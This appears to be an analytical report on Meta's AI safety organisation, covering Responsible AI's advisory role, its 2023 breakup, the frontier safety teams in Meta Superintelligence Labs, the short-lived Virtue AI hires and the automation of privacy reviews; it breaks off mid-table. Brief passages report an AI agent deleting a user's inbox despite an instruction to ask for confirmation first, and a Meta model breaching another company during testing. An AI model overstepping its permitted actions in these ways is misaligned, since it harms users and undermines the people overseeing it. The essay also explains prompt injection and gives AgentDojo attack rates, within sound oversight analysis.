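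Joel Kaplan was Facebook's vice president for global public policy, and members of his team took fairness to mean that a model shouldn't affect conservatives more than liberals. According to a former researcher whose work they reviewed, they blocked models that did and demanded changes. They once blocked a detector of medical misinformation because it had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. The researcher told Hao that the change Kaplan's team wanted would have left the detector with no effect on misinformation.

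A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied that there was a pattern, said the press had mischaracterized individual cases, and wouldn't comment on the record about the retraining of misinformation models. The account of the medical detector comes from one anonymous researcher. Many of the incidents also happened before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow, so the policy staff weren't necessarily ignoring written guidelines. But if the researcher is right, people outside Responsible AI could hold up a model using a definition of fairness that Responsible AI rejected.

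### The changes of 2022

Quiñonero Candela left in 2021. In June 2022 Andrew Bosworth, by then chief technology officer, announced that Meta would break up its central AI division, and Pesenti left the company. Meta (2022) said product groups would now own the AI systems they used.

The teams for recommendations, advertising and user protection went to product engineering. Responsible AI went to Social Impact, whose main work was tools for nonprofits. Bosworth gave no separate reason for that choice. A team outside product engineering may find it easier to criticize a product, since its managers don't depend on the product's growth. But Responsible AI no longer shared a boss with the people who built the recommendation models, so any dispute with them had to go higher up the company to reach someone in charge of both teams.

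The team's subject matter stayed much the same. In its review of the year's work, Meta (2023) listed preventing bias in ad delivery, new datasets, more openness about AI models, and giving people more control over what they see. The last of these relates more closely to the news feed, but it leaves users to deal with the problem.

Responsible Innovation, the team of about two dozen that Meta closed in September 2022, covered a broader range of subjects than Responsible AI. Margaret Stewart, a vice president of product design, founded it. *Breadth & depth* (Stewart, 2021) lists ten areas the team considered, including civic engagement, constructive discourse and well-being. Polarization would fit under constructive discourse. Stewart compared the team to a family doctor who gives early advice and refers patients to specialists. When the pandemic began, for example, the team advised those working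 on COVID-19 products to think about misinformation and about people who might exploit a tool for profit.

Responsible Innovation could advise product teams but couldn't make them follow its advice. In the usual case Stewart described, a product team came to it for help early in the design process. Other teams, such as privacy and safety, reviewed the product before launch.

Fortune linked the closure to cost cutting as profits fell, though closing so small a team can't have saved much money, especially as Meta expected most of the members to stay. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*, Meta said it still supported the team's goals but preferred teams devoted to specific issues.

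Stewart had founded the team because subjects like privacy and safety overlap and can conflict, and she wanted somebody to look at all of them early on. Specialists know more about their own subject, but a privacy expert and a safety expert in separate teams might each give good advice about a new messaging feature without noticing that they contradict each other.

### What the team could require

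Outside auditors looked at Responsible AI's powers in 2020 as part of a review of civil rights at Facebook. Relman Colfax's *Facebook’s Civil Rights Audit* describes Fairness Flow as a voluntary pilot that wasn't yet open to every team. From December 2019, product teams with a concern about bias or privacy could also ask a small group of experts for advice, then carry on alone or ask for more help. The auditors wanted Facebook to make its fairness guidance mandatory company-wide and to test existing models regularly. They couldn't judge whether the pilots worked, partly because Facebook hadn't given them full access to the details.

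By March 2021, Facebook had opened the tool to product teams across the company but still didn't require them to use it. Three weeks after Hao's article, Kloumann and a colleague, Jonathan Tannen, described its use as "currently optional" in Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better for everyone* (2021). They wrote that Facebook aimed to require full fairness assessments in time, and that product teams ultimately decided how to measure fairness.

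They explained that no single measure suits every product. That is a good argument against forcing one test on every team, but a weaker one against requiring each team to choose a test, run it and explain the result to someone outside the team. Os Keyes, a University of Washington researcher, summed up Facebook's position for VentureBeat as "we don't even make everyone do the thing."

Fairness could also have become an obligation in other ways. Instagram's Equity team wanted every Instagram model to have a model card, which included a Fairness Flow assessment, by the end of 2022, but this was a product group's target for its own models. Facebook also named fairness among the core expectations that guided its Privacy Review. A reviewer could presumably have raised a fairness problem there, but a general expectation is harder to enforce than a required test with a pass mark.

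Voluntary advice sometimes changed products. When Facebook built a camera for Portal, its video-calling device, it found that the camera was worse at following people of certain skin tones or a certain gender. Engineers used the team's guidelines to build better test data, and improved the camera. During India's 2019 election, Facebook used Fairness Flow to check that a model for finding political content was accurate across languages and regions.

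In both cases the fairer model was also the better one, so the product team had its own reasons to accept the advice. Bakalar and colleagues note that many successful fairness fixes at other companies were of this kind. It would have been harder to persuade a team to accept a fix that reduced engagement. Hao found that Facebook still tied pay incentives to engagement and growth, so an engineer who made such a fix might have earned less.

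On this evidence, Responsible AI could decide what its guidelines recommended and how its tool worked, and it could advise product teams that were willing to listen. There is no public sign that it could require a test or a fix, or delay a launch, before Meta broke it up in November 2023. The team's founders had talked in 2018 about stopping projects that broke their guidelines, but in 2021 Kloumann and Tannen wrote that Facebook was still designing a process it could require its teams to follow.

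## The 2023 breakup of the Responsible AI team

Meta broke up the Responsible AI team in November 2023, about five and a half years after its founding. The Information reported the breakup, citing an internal post, and Meta confirmed it on November 18. Most members moved to the generative AI group, formed that February to build products that produce text and images. The others went to AI infrastructure, which makes the systems and tools Meta needs to develop and run its AI products, according to Verdict.

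A Meta spokesperson told Reuters by email that the company was moving the staff to bring them "closer to the development of core products and technologies" (Kaur, 2023, *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups*). The members who moved to generative AI would also keep supporting "relevant cross-Meta efforts" on responsible AI. In the statements quoted in the press, Meta didn't list those efforts or name anyone who would lead them.

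The two destinations are a little odd given that reason. The news feed and advertising were surely core products, and the team had spent years on bias in the models behind them. But Meta didn't mention anyone moving to the groups that ran those models. Members who went to AI infrastructure may have kept tools such as Fairness Flow working for the ranking engineers, but most of the team joined a group with different products.

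Some reports made the team sound more powerful than it was. Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023) describes it as "dedicated to regulating the safety" of Meta's AI ventures, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that Meta had abolished an internal regulator. But the team could apparently only advise, so Meta gave up a group of specialists whom any part of the company could consult, which is a smaller loss than a regulator would have been.

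### The cuts before the breakup

By November the team was already much weaker. IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* cites a Business Insider report that a restructuring earlier in 2023 included layoffs and left "a shell of a team." The team also had little control over its own work and had to negotiate at length to put its ideas into practice. The Decoder mentions "a series of shakeups" within the team. Most of these accounts retell either Business Insider or The Information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be.

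Meta didn't say how many people it was moving, so "most" is hard to interpret. If the team had shrunk from 100 people to 30, for example, "most" could have meant as few as 16.

Fortune (2023) reported in March that AI ethics groups had been among the first cut as technology companies tried to save money. Twitter had cut its team the previous autumn, and Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team. Meta told Fortune that ethics was still a cornerstone of its AI research.

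Meta gave a similar assurance shortly before the breakup. In a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit, held at the start of November, Meta (2023) wrote that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team." News of the breakup came just over two weeks after the summit. The staff who wrote the paper may not have known what was planned, but Meta had also praised Responsible Innovation, a small advisory team, before closing it in 2022. Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, noted that one of the company's vice presidents had praised the team only a year earlier. These cases suggest that Meta's public praise for a team is a poor guide to how long the team will last.

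Outsiders suggested several motives besides the one Meta gave. Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, linked the breakup to Zuckerberg's "year of efficiency," when Meta laid off staff and merged teams. Michael Bennett, who led work on responsible AI at Northeastern University, told TechTarget that the team might not have contributed enough to revenue. He also thought Meta might expect that within six to twelve months it would need help with legal compliance more than advice from its own ethicists. President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI safety, and European governments were negotiating the EU's AI Act.

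These were guesses, and Bennett presented his as possibilities that could all be true at once. If Meta did expect American rules to take over part of the team's role, relying on them turned out badly for safety, because Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

### The case for embedding

The best argument for embedding safety staff in the groups that build the products is that safety work can start earlier. Software developers use the term "shift left" for moving security checks earlier in a project, and Computing interpreted the breakup as a first step toward doing the same with responsibility and ethics in AI.

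Suppose engineers are building a tool that generates pictures of people for advertisements, and few of their training photos show people with dark skin. A specialist who works with the engineers can ask for more photos of dark-skinned people before training starts. If a reviewer first sees the tool when it is finished, the engineers could retrain the model, which is expensive, or add a filter that hides only some of the bad results.

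Embedded specialists also learn how the product works, so they are less likely to recommend something impossible. Kashyap Kompella, who runs the analyst firm RPA2AI Research, told TechTarget that ethics and engineering teams could both gain from understanding each other's goals and constraints. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* is mostly critical of the breakup but accepts that embedded staff could offer "alternative voices" during development.

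Meta had already used this reasoning for its other AI teams in June 2022, when it broke up its central AI division and argued that centralized work reaches its limits when "the last mile proves to be too far for downstream teams" (Meta, 2022). In 2023, it applied the same approach to Responsible AI, which it had left outside the product groups in 2022.

The 2022 plan included safeguards for work that product groups might neglect. Those groups had to invest in advancing AI as well as in supporting their existing systems, and Joelle Pineau, one of the heads of FAIR, would lead a group that evaluated progress across the company. Meta announced no similar requirement in 2023 that the generative AI group spend a certain amount on safety, or that anyone outside the group check whether it did.

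The team's history gives some support for embedding. Its advice worked best when engineers wanted it, as with the Portal camera, and more contact with engineers might have produced more cases like that. Having a separate team also didn't keep bias out of Meta's new generative products. IBTimes UK mentions a WhatsApp feature that made biased stickers in response to certain prompts, a problem people had noticed before the breakup. It isn't known whether anyone had asked Responsible AI to check the feature.

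Embedding safety specialists in product teams is less likely to help when safety conflicts with product goals. A specialist who wants to delay a popular feature has to persuade a manager whose success depends on launching it. That manager may also decide the specialist's pay and promotion.

### The case for a central team

A central team is independent because its boss isn't responsible for the launch. In principle, its members can write an unwelcome report without risking their next promotion. They can also apply one standard everywhere, so that Instagram doesn't allow a chatbot to do what WhatsApp forbids. If they disagree with a product's managers, they can take the matter to a senior executive through their own managers.

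The Responsible AI team's guidelines were voluntary, and until 2022 it shared a boss with engineers whose models it might criticize. Its failures are weak evidence against central teams in general, because Meta never gave it the authority that would have made independence useful.

Being central didn't make the team secure either. When its founding leader, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left in June 2021, he wrote that Responsible AI was "now one of the core groups in the AI org," as quoted by The Org, a website that publishes company organization charts. Meta dispersed the team's members less than two and a half years later.

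Embedded staff also depend on how long their host group lasts. In May 2025, 18 months after the breakup, Meta split its generative AI organization into a products team and a team called AGI Foundations. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, wrote in a memo quoted by Axios that he wanted to give each group more ownership while "minimizing (but making explicit) team dependencies." Minimizing dependencies makes sense as a way to speed up engineering, but it can be a problem for safety work, because a meaningful safety check requires the product team to wait for another team's result.

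The most relevant later case came in August 2025, when Reuters revealed that Meta's chatbot standards allowed romantic conversations with children. Specialists placed near the developers should have caught this kind of mistake early.

Embedding doesn't fully explain the failure. The legal and public policy staff who approved the standards presumably didn't report to the people building the chatbots, yet they failed too.

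Kompella advises his clients to combine the two approaches, with ethics specialists working alongside engineers during development and a separate group overseeing risk, legal and compliance questions. Meta's product risk review played a role similar to that of the separate group, but Meta later began to automate it. EPIC, an American privacy advocacy group, criticized the change as a turn away from human judgement. The separate check matters more when embedded staff miss a problem or lose an argument, so weakening it also weakens the case for the 2023 breakup.

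### Where some of the members went

Only a few careers can be traced, mostly through biographies on event and company pages. Cristian Canton Ferrer's is the best documented. He joined Facebook's Community Integrity division in 2016, created a red team for AI systems in 2020 and led Responsible AI from 2021, according to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *BSC appoints Cristian Canton as associate director* (2025). The center announced in June 2025 that it had hired him.

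The announcement describes Canton as the head of Responsible AI throughout that period, with no interruption in 2023. It also credits him with a key role in making successive versions of Meta's Llama models safer. Unimore's *Cristian Canton Ferrer*, an Italian university's page for a talk he gave, adds that he had recently taken on all aspects of responsible AI for generative AI. So Canton kept the title after the breakup, and some organized work probably continued, with more attention to generative models. But a biography written for a new employer is likely to be flattering, and this one doesn't show how many people he still led.

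Rachad Alao, the team's former engineering director, left for Google, where he led applied responsible AI work. He then returned to run Meta's Generative AI Trust and Safety organization, which worked on making models such as Llama safe, according to AI Council's *Rachad Alao*. The page is undated, so it is unclear whether he returned before or after the breakup.

Esteban Arcaute also stayed in the field at Meta. The Org's *Esteban Arcaute* lists him as a former senior director of Responsible AI who then became its technical engineering lead and oversaw its research agenda. This page doesn't give a date for the change either.

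Meta also hired from outside. Ella Irwin, who had run trust and safety products at X and integrity at Stability AI, became the product leader for generative AI safety, according to Credo AI's *Ella Irwin*. The Org's *Ella Irwin* lists her as Head of AI Trust at Meta Superintelligence Labs "since July 2024." Meta didn't create that division until June 2025, so July 2024 is probably when she joined the company. If so, Meta seems to have kept a senior safety post through the reorganization.

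All four were senior enough that someone published their biographies. The engineers and researchers who worked for them are much harder to trace, but their later jobs are what would show whether the team's work continued at close to its old scale.

### How to tell embedding from dissolution

Embedding a team can look identical to dissolving it on the day of the announcement, because the members get new managers either way. The differences appear over the following year or two.

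| Sign | If the company has embedded the team | If it has dissolved the team |
|---|---|---|
| Named leads | A known person is responsible for safety in each product group | Nobody in particular is responsible |
| Headcount | About as many people still spend their time on safety | Members leave or drift into ordinary product work |
| Publications | Papers, tools and test results continue on the old subjects | They stop, or some subjects disappear |
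| Route for disagreement | Specialists can take an objection past the product's managers | The product's managers have the last word |

Meta does fairly well on the first sign. Canton, Alao and Irwin all held safety titles connected with generative AI, though a comparable lead for the news feed or advertising is harder to find. Outsiders can't check the second sign, because Meta published no headcount for the team before the breakup or for its former members afterward.

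Meta's reassurances don't fill that gap, because a company would probably issue similar statements whether the work was growing or ending. In 2023 its spokesman, Jon Carvill, said that the company continued "to prioritise and invest in" responsible AI. People Matters reported that Meta gave a similar assurance when it parted with Virtue AI's staff in October 2026.

Publications are easier to check. A few weeks after the breakup, Meta announced Purple Llama, a collection of safety tools for people who build with generative models, which suggests that its work on generative AI safety continued. To tell whether work on fairness in ads or recommendations also continued, an outsider would need to look for new work on those systems.

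Safety staff most need a way to escalate disagreements when safety conflicts with a launch date. Meta didn't announce one in 2023, and the rules it published for frontier models in April 2026 cover only catastrophic harm. Meta hasn't made clear how a specialist who found in testing that a sticker generator was biased could take the problem above the product's managers.

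## Where safety and alignment researchers sit in Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta's frontier safety staff work mostly inside Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the division that builds its frontier models. MSL's head, Alexandr Wang, reports to Mark Zuckerberg. A manager who wants to launch a model and a researcher who wants to delay it may therefore both work for Wang.

The Information's organization chart of MSL, which it sells to subscribers, covered more than 60 leaders and researchers in January 2026. Nearly 30 of them reported directly to Wang. Weekly half-hour meetings with each direct report would take him about 15 hours a week, so even a safety lead who reports to him may not get much of his attention. Other evidence about the safety teams comes from model reports, job advertisements and a leaked memo.

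### The teams Meta has named

Two teams, the "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and the "AI Security Team," signed the safety reports that Meta published on its Muse models between April and July 2026. In the AI industry, "preparedness" means working out before a release whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

Meta's April *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* identifies the leads for several areas in its author list. Zifan (Sail) Wang led the work on adversarial robustness, which is how well a model resists attempts to trick it. Miles Turpin led the main tests of the model's behavior, and Felix Binder led a more open-ended exploration of it. Both also studied how people might lose control of a model. Nathaniel Li was the governance lead and worked on getting the model to refuse requests about chemical and biological weapons.

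Meta put "MSL" in front of only the first team's name in the bylines, so the AI Security Team may not belong to MSL. The April report has a section on protecting the model's weights from theft, which a security department serving the whole company could plausibly have written.

Job advertisements add three more names. In December 2025 Meta advertised a job on a Safety Alignment team in MSL (*AI Research Scientist*). Meta's *Research Engineer* (2026), posted in April, has "AI Trust" in its title, but its text describes a job on a team called Safety System and Foundations. Meta also advertised for that team without mentioning AI Trust. AI Trust could be a larger group that contains the team, or the two names could refer to the same people.

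The advertisements for Safety Alignment and for Safety System and Foundations also list nearly the same duties in the same order. New staff will build datasets for "safety alignment" in one and for "safety system and foundations" in the other. Meta may have renamed a team between December and April, or a recruiter may have reused an old text. The three names could refer to one, two or three teams.

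| Team | Evidence for it | Reporting line | People known by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness, Red Teaming and Alignment | Bylines of three model reports, 2026 | Probably the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under Wang (inferred from the director's duties) | Summer Yue, Nathaniel Li and the area leads |
| AI Security Team | The same bylines | Unknown; possibly outside MSL | None identified |
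| Safety Alignment | Job advertisement, December 2025 | In MSL; manager unknown | None identified |
| Safety System and Foundations | Job advertisements, one from April 2026 | In MSL; manager unknown | None identified |
| AI Trust | Title of the April advertisement | In MSL; manager unknown | Ella Irwin, if her title of Head of AI Trust refers to this group |

The advertised jobs are mostly about making models safer. New staff would train models to follow Meta's safety policies, build tools to monitor the models, and quickly fix weaknesses. None of the listed duties involves judging whether a model is safe enough to release. In its April report, Meta credits "Mitigation Teams" separately from the people who ran the tests, and the advertised teams may be among those Mitigation Teams.

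Meta doesn't completely separate building safeguards from testing them. Aidan Boyd, for example, worked on both evaluations and mitigations for chemical and biological risks. Combining the two can help, because someone who has built a filter often knows where it is likely to fail. But that person also has a reason to conclude that the filter works. It would help if the tester could report a failure to somebody who isn't responsible for the safeguard, but the Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for both assessment and mitigation.

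The April author list also shows that Meta's safety work after 2023 built on earlier work at the company. Rachad Alao, the former engineering director of Responsible AI, is listed among the mitigation staff. At least seven others had written earlier papers on security testing or automated red teaming with Meta colleagues. Four of those seven worked on the first paper from Purple Llama, Meta's collection of safety tools, and four wrote a later paper with Cristian Canton Ferrer, who had led Responsible AI. Ivan Evtimov worked on both.

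Other authors have ties to Scale AI, the data-labeling company that Alexandr Wang ran before he joined Meta. Summer Yue led research there, and at least five people on the list, including Zifan Wang and Nathaniel Li, had previously written papers with her. People who have worked together can get started quickly and may find it easier to tell each other that a test was badly designed. But if several of them owe their jobs to the same executive, they may find it harder to oppose him. Coauthorship can't show whether any of this happened.

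### Who is the Director of Alignment and Risk?

Meta doesn't name the Director of Alignment and Risk in its Advanced AI Scaling Framework or in the governance sections of its model reports.

Yue is the most likely holder. TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025), a podcast summary that spells her name "Summer U," reported in July that she was joining MSL to work on alignment and safety. It also said she had spent six years at Google DeepMind before Scale AI. The summary is a weak source, but later reports agree about her work at Meta. Fortune (2026) gave her title in March as director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research." Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* called her Director of Alignment.

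Both articles were about an accident in February. Yue had told OpenClaw, an AI agent, to ask for confirmation before doing anything to her email, but it started deleting her inbox anyway. She thought the inbox might have been too large. When an agent runs out of room for the text it is working on, it compresses that text, and may have lost her instruction that way. The accident is a small example of the kind of failure she studies, but it doesn't show how much authority she has at Meta.

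The April report is better evidence. Meta listed Yue in it as a senior contributor and the only contact for readers. The framework makes the Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for these reports, so the director would be a natural contact.

But neither of Yue's reported titles includes "risk." Meta could have changed her title when it published the framework in April, or it could have given the post to someone else. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), from June, lists both Li and Yue as contacts, but the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), from July, lists only Li. Yue may have handed over the correspondence, or her job may have changed.

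So Yue is the best guess from the public evidence, but it doesn't establish who holds the post. The director's identity matters because the director helps decide whether Meta can release a frontier model. If a model later caused serious harm, a regulator could ask Meta for the name, but outside researchers and journalists wouldn't know whose judgement to question. A publicly named director would also risk their reputation by approving a model too early, which might make it easier to resist pressure from colleagues who want to launch it.

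### How many people work on frontier safety?

The author list of Meta's April report is the best public starting point for an estimate. It has at least 117 names:

| Group | Names |
|---|---|
| People with a stated area of work | At least 14 |
| Other contributors | 50 |
| Mitigation teams | 42 |
| Policy team | 5 |
| Senior contributors | 6 |

That doesn't mean Meta had 117 frontier safety specialists. Shengjia Zhao, one of the senior contributors, is MSL's chief scientist. MyBroadband's *Meta Platforms appoints superintelligence chief scientist* reports that Meta hired him from OpenAI to help lead work on models that match or outperform people. He may have given the safety team useful advice, but he doesn't work on safety full-time.

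The same problem probably applies to many people lower down the list. Six of the contributors helped write AIRS-Bench, a set of tasks for testing whether AI agents can do AI research. Meta used it to judge whether Muse Spark could speed up AI development so much that people would lose the ability to evaluate new models. Those six may work on safety all year, or they may have helped with one test and then gone back to improving research agents.

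Meta doesn't state how much time each person on the list spent on frontier safety, so the total could be equal to about 30 full-time employees or at least 117. Without the policy staff and senior contributors, it would be about 30 (14 + 5 + 10.5) if the 14 people with a stated area worked on frontier safety full time, the 50 other contributors gave it a tenth of their time, and the 42 mitigation staff gave it a quarter. It would be at least 117 if everyone on the list worked on frontier safety full time.

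The list can also leave people out. Someone who joined the Safety Alignment team in May couldn't appear on it, and an engineer who keeps the monitoring system running might not count as an author. Meta also contracts out some of the work. For its June report, it used consultants from Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio on chemical and biological risks. If Meta ended one of those contracts, it could lose expertise without its headcount changing.

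The teams' output is another clue to their capacity. They signed the three reports in 72 days, which would be hard for a handful of people. However, Meta reran only some of the April tests for the June report because it was assessing a new way of running an existing model. The pace also doesn't show whether the staff had enough time to follow up on odd results.

Even 117 people would be a small part of MSL. TechYes, which republished an article from The Verge about early departures, describes the division as having thousands of people. If it had 3,000 in April 2026, the 117 would have been about 4% of it, and the equivalent of 30 full-time staff would have been 1%. A small share doesn't necessarily mean neglect, since much of MSL's staff works on products and infrastructure, and a few specialists can test a model that thousands of people helped build. But it does mean safety staff depend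 on other teams for computing time, access to models and fixes.

In September 2026 Wang said that Meta had "meaningfully increased" its investment in safety and alignment, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). He called safety one of the most important topics inside the company and said that Meta hadn't yet had to pause any work over safety concerns. Axios noted that a Meta model had breached another company during testing, after a contractor gave the model internet access.

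Wang was still Chief AI Officer in November. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he wrote that he and Zuckerberg had made safety "a top focus" and had delayed the launch of Muse for months. If safety was the main reason for the delay, it would be better evidence of priorities than a general statement. To check the claim about investment, an outsider would need the number of safety staff, or their budget and share of computing power, from before and after the increase.

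### How the reorganizations affected safety staff

In August 2025, about two months after creating MSL, Meta divided it into four teams, none of which had safety in its name. TBD Lab took on training the most capable models, while FAIR, the older research lab, continued long-term research. The third team worked on products and applied research under Nat Friedman, and the fourth ran infrastructure.

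It isn't clear which of the four, if any, includes the team that signs the model reports. If the team sat in TBD Lab, it would work next to the people who train the models and could learn about a dangerous new ability early. If it sat in Friedman's organization, it would know more about how Meta planned to use a model, but it would work for an executive with products to launch. A separate team directly under Wang would not depend on either group, but it might hear about decisions later.

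The team seems to have had early access to Muse Spark. Meta reports that it evaluated the model at regular intervals during training and then tested the versions it was considering for launch. This is more informative than the team's position on an organization chart, but it doesn't show whether the developers changed anything in response to the team's findings.

Meta cut 600 jobs from MSL in October 2025. Axios reported at the time that the cuts affected FAIR, product and infrastructure staff but not TBD Lab. Safety researchers in TBD Lab would therefore have been better protected than those elsewhere, but no public count shows how many safety staff lost their jobs. Researchers who kept their jobs could also have lost the engineers who ran their tests.

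By December, after the layoffs, Meta was looking for safety researchers again. It advertised a job on the Safety Alignment team for someone with a doctorate and at least three years of research experience in industry, and offered up to $251,000 a year before bonuses and shares. The vacancy could have been a new post or a replacement for someone who had left.

Announced hires don't always become staff. In the summer of 2025 the press counted Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal among the researchers who had left TBD Lab, but a Meta spokesperson told The Verge that neither had ever started in a role there, according to a copy of the article on TechYes. As far as is known, neither was a safety hire, but a count of MSL's safety staff based on recruitment news could also include people who never started.

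The reports from April, June and July all put "MSL" before one safety team's name, so at least that team stayed in MSL when Meta set up a separate AI engineering organization under Andrew Bosworth in March 2026. The change could still affect the team's work. If an engineer under Bosworth and a safety researcher under Wang disagree about how to use a model, their managers may have to go as far as Zuckerberg to find someone in charge of both. Responsible AI had a similar problem after 2022.

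### The Virtue AI hires

Meta's most prominent attempt to hire a whole team of safety specialists lasted a little over three months. On June 25, 2026, Axios reported in *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* that MSL was hiring Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the founders of the startup Virtue AI, along with other members of its staff.

Besides automated red teaming, Virtue AI sold tools for controlling AI systems while they run and for managing AI risks inside a company. It had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards institute, NIST, according to Gold. Song was also a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where she co-directed a research center on responsible and decentralized AI, according to the Korean article *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026).

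Meta wanted the team partly because it was building AI agents, which can act for users as well as answer questions. Someone who tricks a chatbot may get it to write something harmful, but tricking an agent may also get it to send a user's files to a stranger, because it has access to other programs. In the internal memo that Axios saw, Meta presented the hires as a way to keep its products and increasingly capable agents safe and reliable.

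The results in the April report show why Meta could use the help. AgentDojo, a public test, measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. The attacks worked on Muse Spark 11.7% of the time, compared with 2.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July, two weeks after the news of the hires, Meta reported a rate of 0.7% for Muse Spark 1.1. Meta's existing staff probably made most of that improvement before Virtue AI's people arrived.

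Meta hired Virtue AI's team rather than buying the whole company. It had done the same in March with the people behind Dreamer, a startup that helped users build agents. Hiring a team is a quick way to get people who already know how to work together. But if they leave, Meta may keep little beyond what they built or taught colleagues while there. Meta and Virtue AI didn't disclose the terms, so it isn't clear whether Meta also got rights to the startup's tools.

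On October 2, Gold reported that Meta was letting the Virtue AI employees go. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone blamed clashing work styles and said "the arrangement didn't work out as planned."

That explanation could describe several different disputes. The founders may have wanted to publish research that Meta wanted to keep private, disliked working on a large company's schedule, or asked for more testing before a launch. They may also have got on badly with their managers for reasons unrelated to safety. Stone spoke only for Meta, so his statement isn't enough to tell which it was. The speed of the split suggests that the two sides hadn't agreed in enough detail on what the team would do.

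The reporting lines may have made the arrangement harder. Li and Song were to report to Friedman, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR. Fortune (2025) reports that Fergus co-founded FAIR with Yann LeCun more than a decade ago and returned to run it in May 2025 after five years away. None of the three founders was to report to the Director of Alignment and Risk, though Meta may have made other arrangements that the memo didn't mention.

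This suggests that Meta hired them mainly to make its agents safer and do research, rather than to judge whether a frontier model was safe to release. It makes sense for the people who design protections for agents to work for the head of products, because engineers have to build those protections into the products. A long research project may be better off at FAIR, where the next launch is less likely to interrupt it.

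The founders had run a company together, but now they had two bosses with different goals. The division they joined already had a red teaming group, probably under a third manager. If both groups wanted to run the same attacks on the same model, someone had to decide which results counted. The reporting lines alone didn't settle this, though Meta may have done so in advance.

If Song had found in August that strangers could trick one of Meta's shopping agents into sending them a user's money, she would have taken the problem to Friedman. The main advantage of this arrangement is that Friedman could have told the product engineers to fix it that day. If Friedman had decided to launch the agent anyway, Song could have tried to persuade Wang or asked the red teaming group for support, but either would have meant going around her own manager.

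## The automation of product risk reviews

Product risk review is the main check before most Meta launches. Frontier models have separate approval rules, but most launches don't involve one. Until 2025, people did almost all of these reviews, and a launch needed their approval. Reviewers could therefore block a launch, which the Responsible AI team apparently never could. Meta has since automated much of the process.

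### The legal basis

Part of the review is legally required. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, issued an order on how Facebook handled users' data. In 2019 the US government accused the company of violating the order, for instance by misleading users about how much control they had over their information. Facebook neither admitted nor denied this, but it paid a record $5 billion and accepted stricter terms.

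Under the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), Meta must review every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it. The review must cover the risks to users' information, the safeguards, and whether Meta tells users enough and gets their consent where necessary. Meta must record whether it approved the proposal, approved it on condition that the team adds safeguards, or rejected it.

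Riskier launches need a longer written report. These launches include completely new products, products for minors, and anything that uses health, financial or biometric data. The report must list safeguards that Meta knew about but didn't adopt, and explain why. If a launch later goes wrong, the report could show whether Meta had considered a safeguard that would have helped.

Every quarter, Meta's compliance officers must send these reports and a list of all privacy decisions to Mark Zuckerberg and to an outside assessor. The assessor examines the whole privacy program every two years for 20 years, and may not rely mainly on what Meta's managers say about it. A committee of independent board members also meets the assessor each quarter, partly without managers in the room. Meta can't remove Michel Protti as chief privacy officer for product unless a majority of the committee agrees. As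 far as is known, nobody who led Responsible AI had similar protection.

The order doesn't require a person to carry out the product reviews. For outside app developers, it lists manual reviews and automated scans among the ways Meta must check compliance, but it has no such wording for Meta's own launches. It also requires Meta to reconsider its program when more efficient technology becomes available. So automating the reviews doesn't seem to violate the order in itself, as long as the reviews still work.

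The order also protects only information about users. Its use of "integrity" refers to protecting data against corruption or falsification, not to harmful posts. If a change to the news feed made false rumors spread faster, the order would require Meta to review the change for privacy but not for its effect on the rumors. Meta's reviews of that kind of harm depend on its own policies and on other laws.

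In 2023 the FTC proposed a much stronger check, under which Meta would have needed the assessor's written confirmation that its privacy program had no material gaps before releasing anything new. *FTC attempts end run to ban Meta from monetizing minors data* (2023), a critical commentary, objected that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches." Meta's current description of its risk review doesn't mention any such confirmation.

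### How people reviewed a launch

Experts often used to spend hours collecting information and filling in standard forms before they could start a review, according to *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026).

Several departments then discussed the product. Meta's *Privacy Program Manager, AI Product*, a job advertisement from before the automation, describes a manager who would review AI features with product managers, lawyers, and policy, marketing and security staff. The manager would lead them to "consensus-based" ways of reducing the risks. Engineers also checked design documents and took part in code reviews, according to Meta's *Privacy Engineer, Implementation Review*.

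The word "consensus" suggests that reviewers negotiated more often than they refused. They might, for example, have accepted a location feature if the product team turned it off by default for teenagers. But the team had good reason to negotiate, because it couldn't launch without approval.

*Privacy Review for Non-Maniacs* (Cohn-Gordon and Fonarov, 2026), by two Meta engineers, makes a good case against this way of working. It compares the process to making programmers fill in a questionnaire about their software tests and send screenshots to another team as proof, when a computer could run the tests. If Meta must be able to delete a user's data on request, a script that looks for data it can't delete is better evidence than a screenshot, and the script can run again after somebody changes the code.

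The number of reviews was another reason to automate. Meta (2025) reported in January that its privacy reviews covered an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month.

### What changed in 2025

Protti told staff in March 2025 that the company was "empowering product teams." Two months later, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025), citing internal documents, reported that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. The change was already under way, and one employee said it had sped up in April and May.

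| Stage | Earlier process | New process in the internal documents |
|---|---|---|
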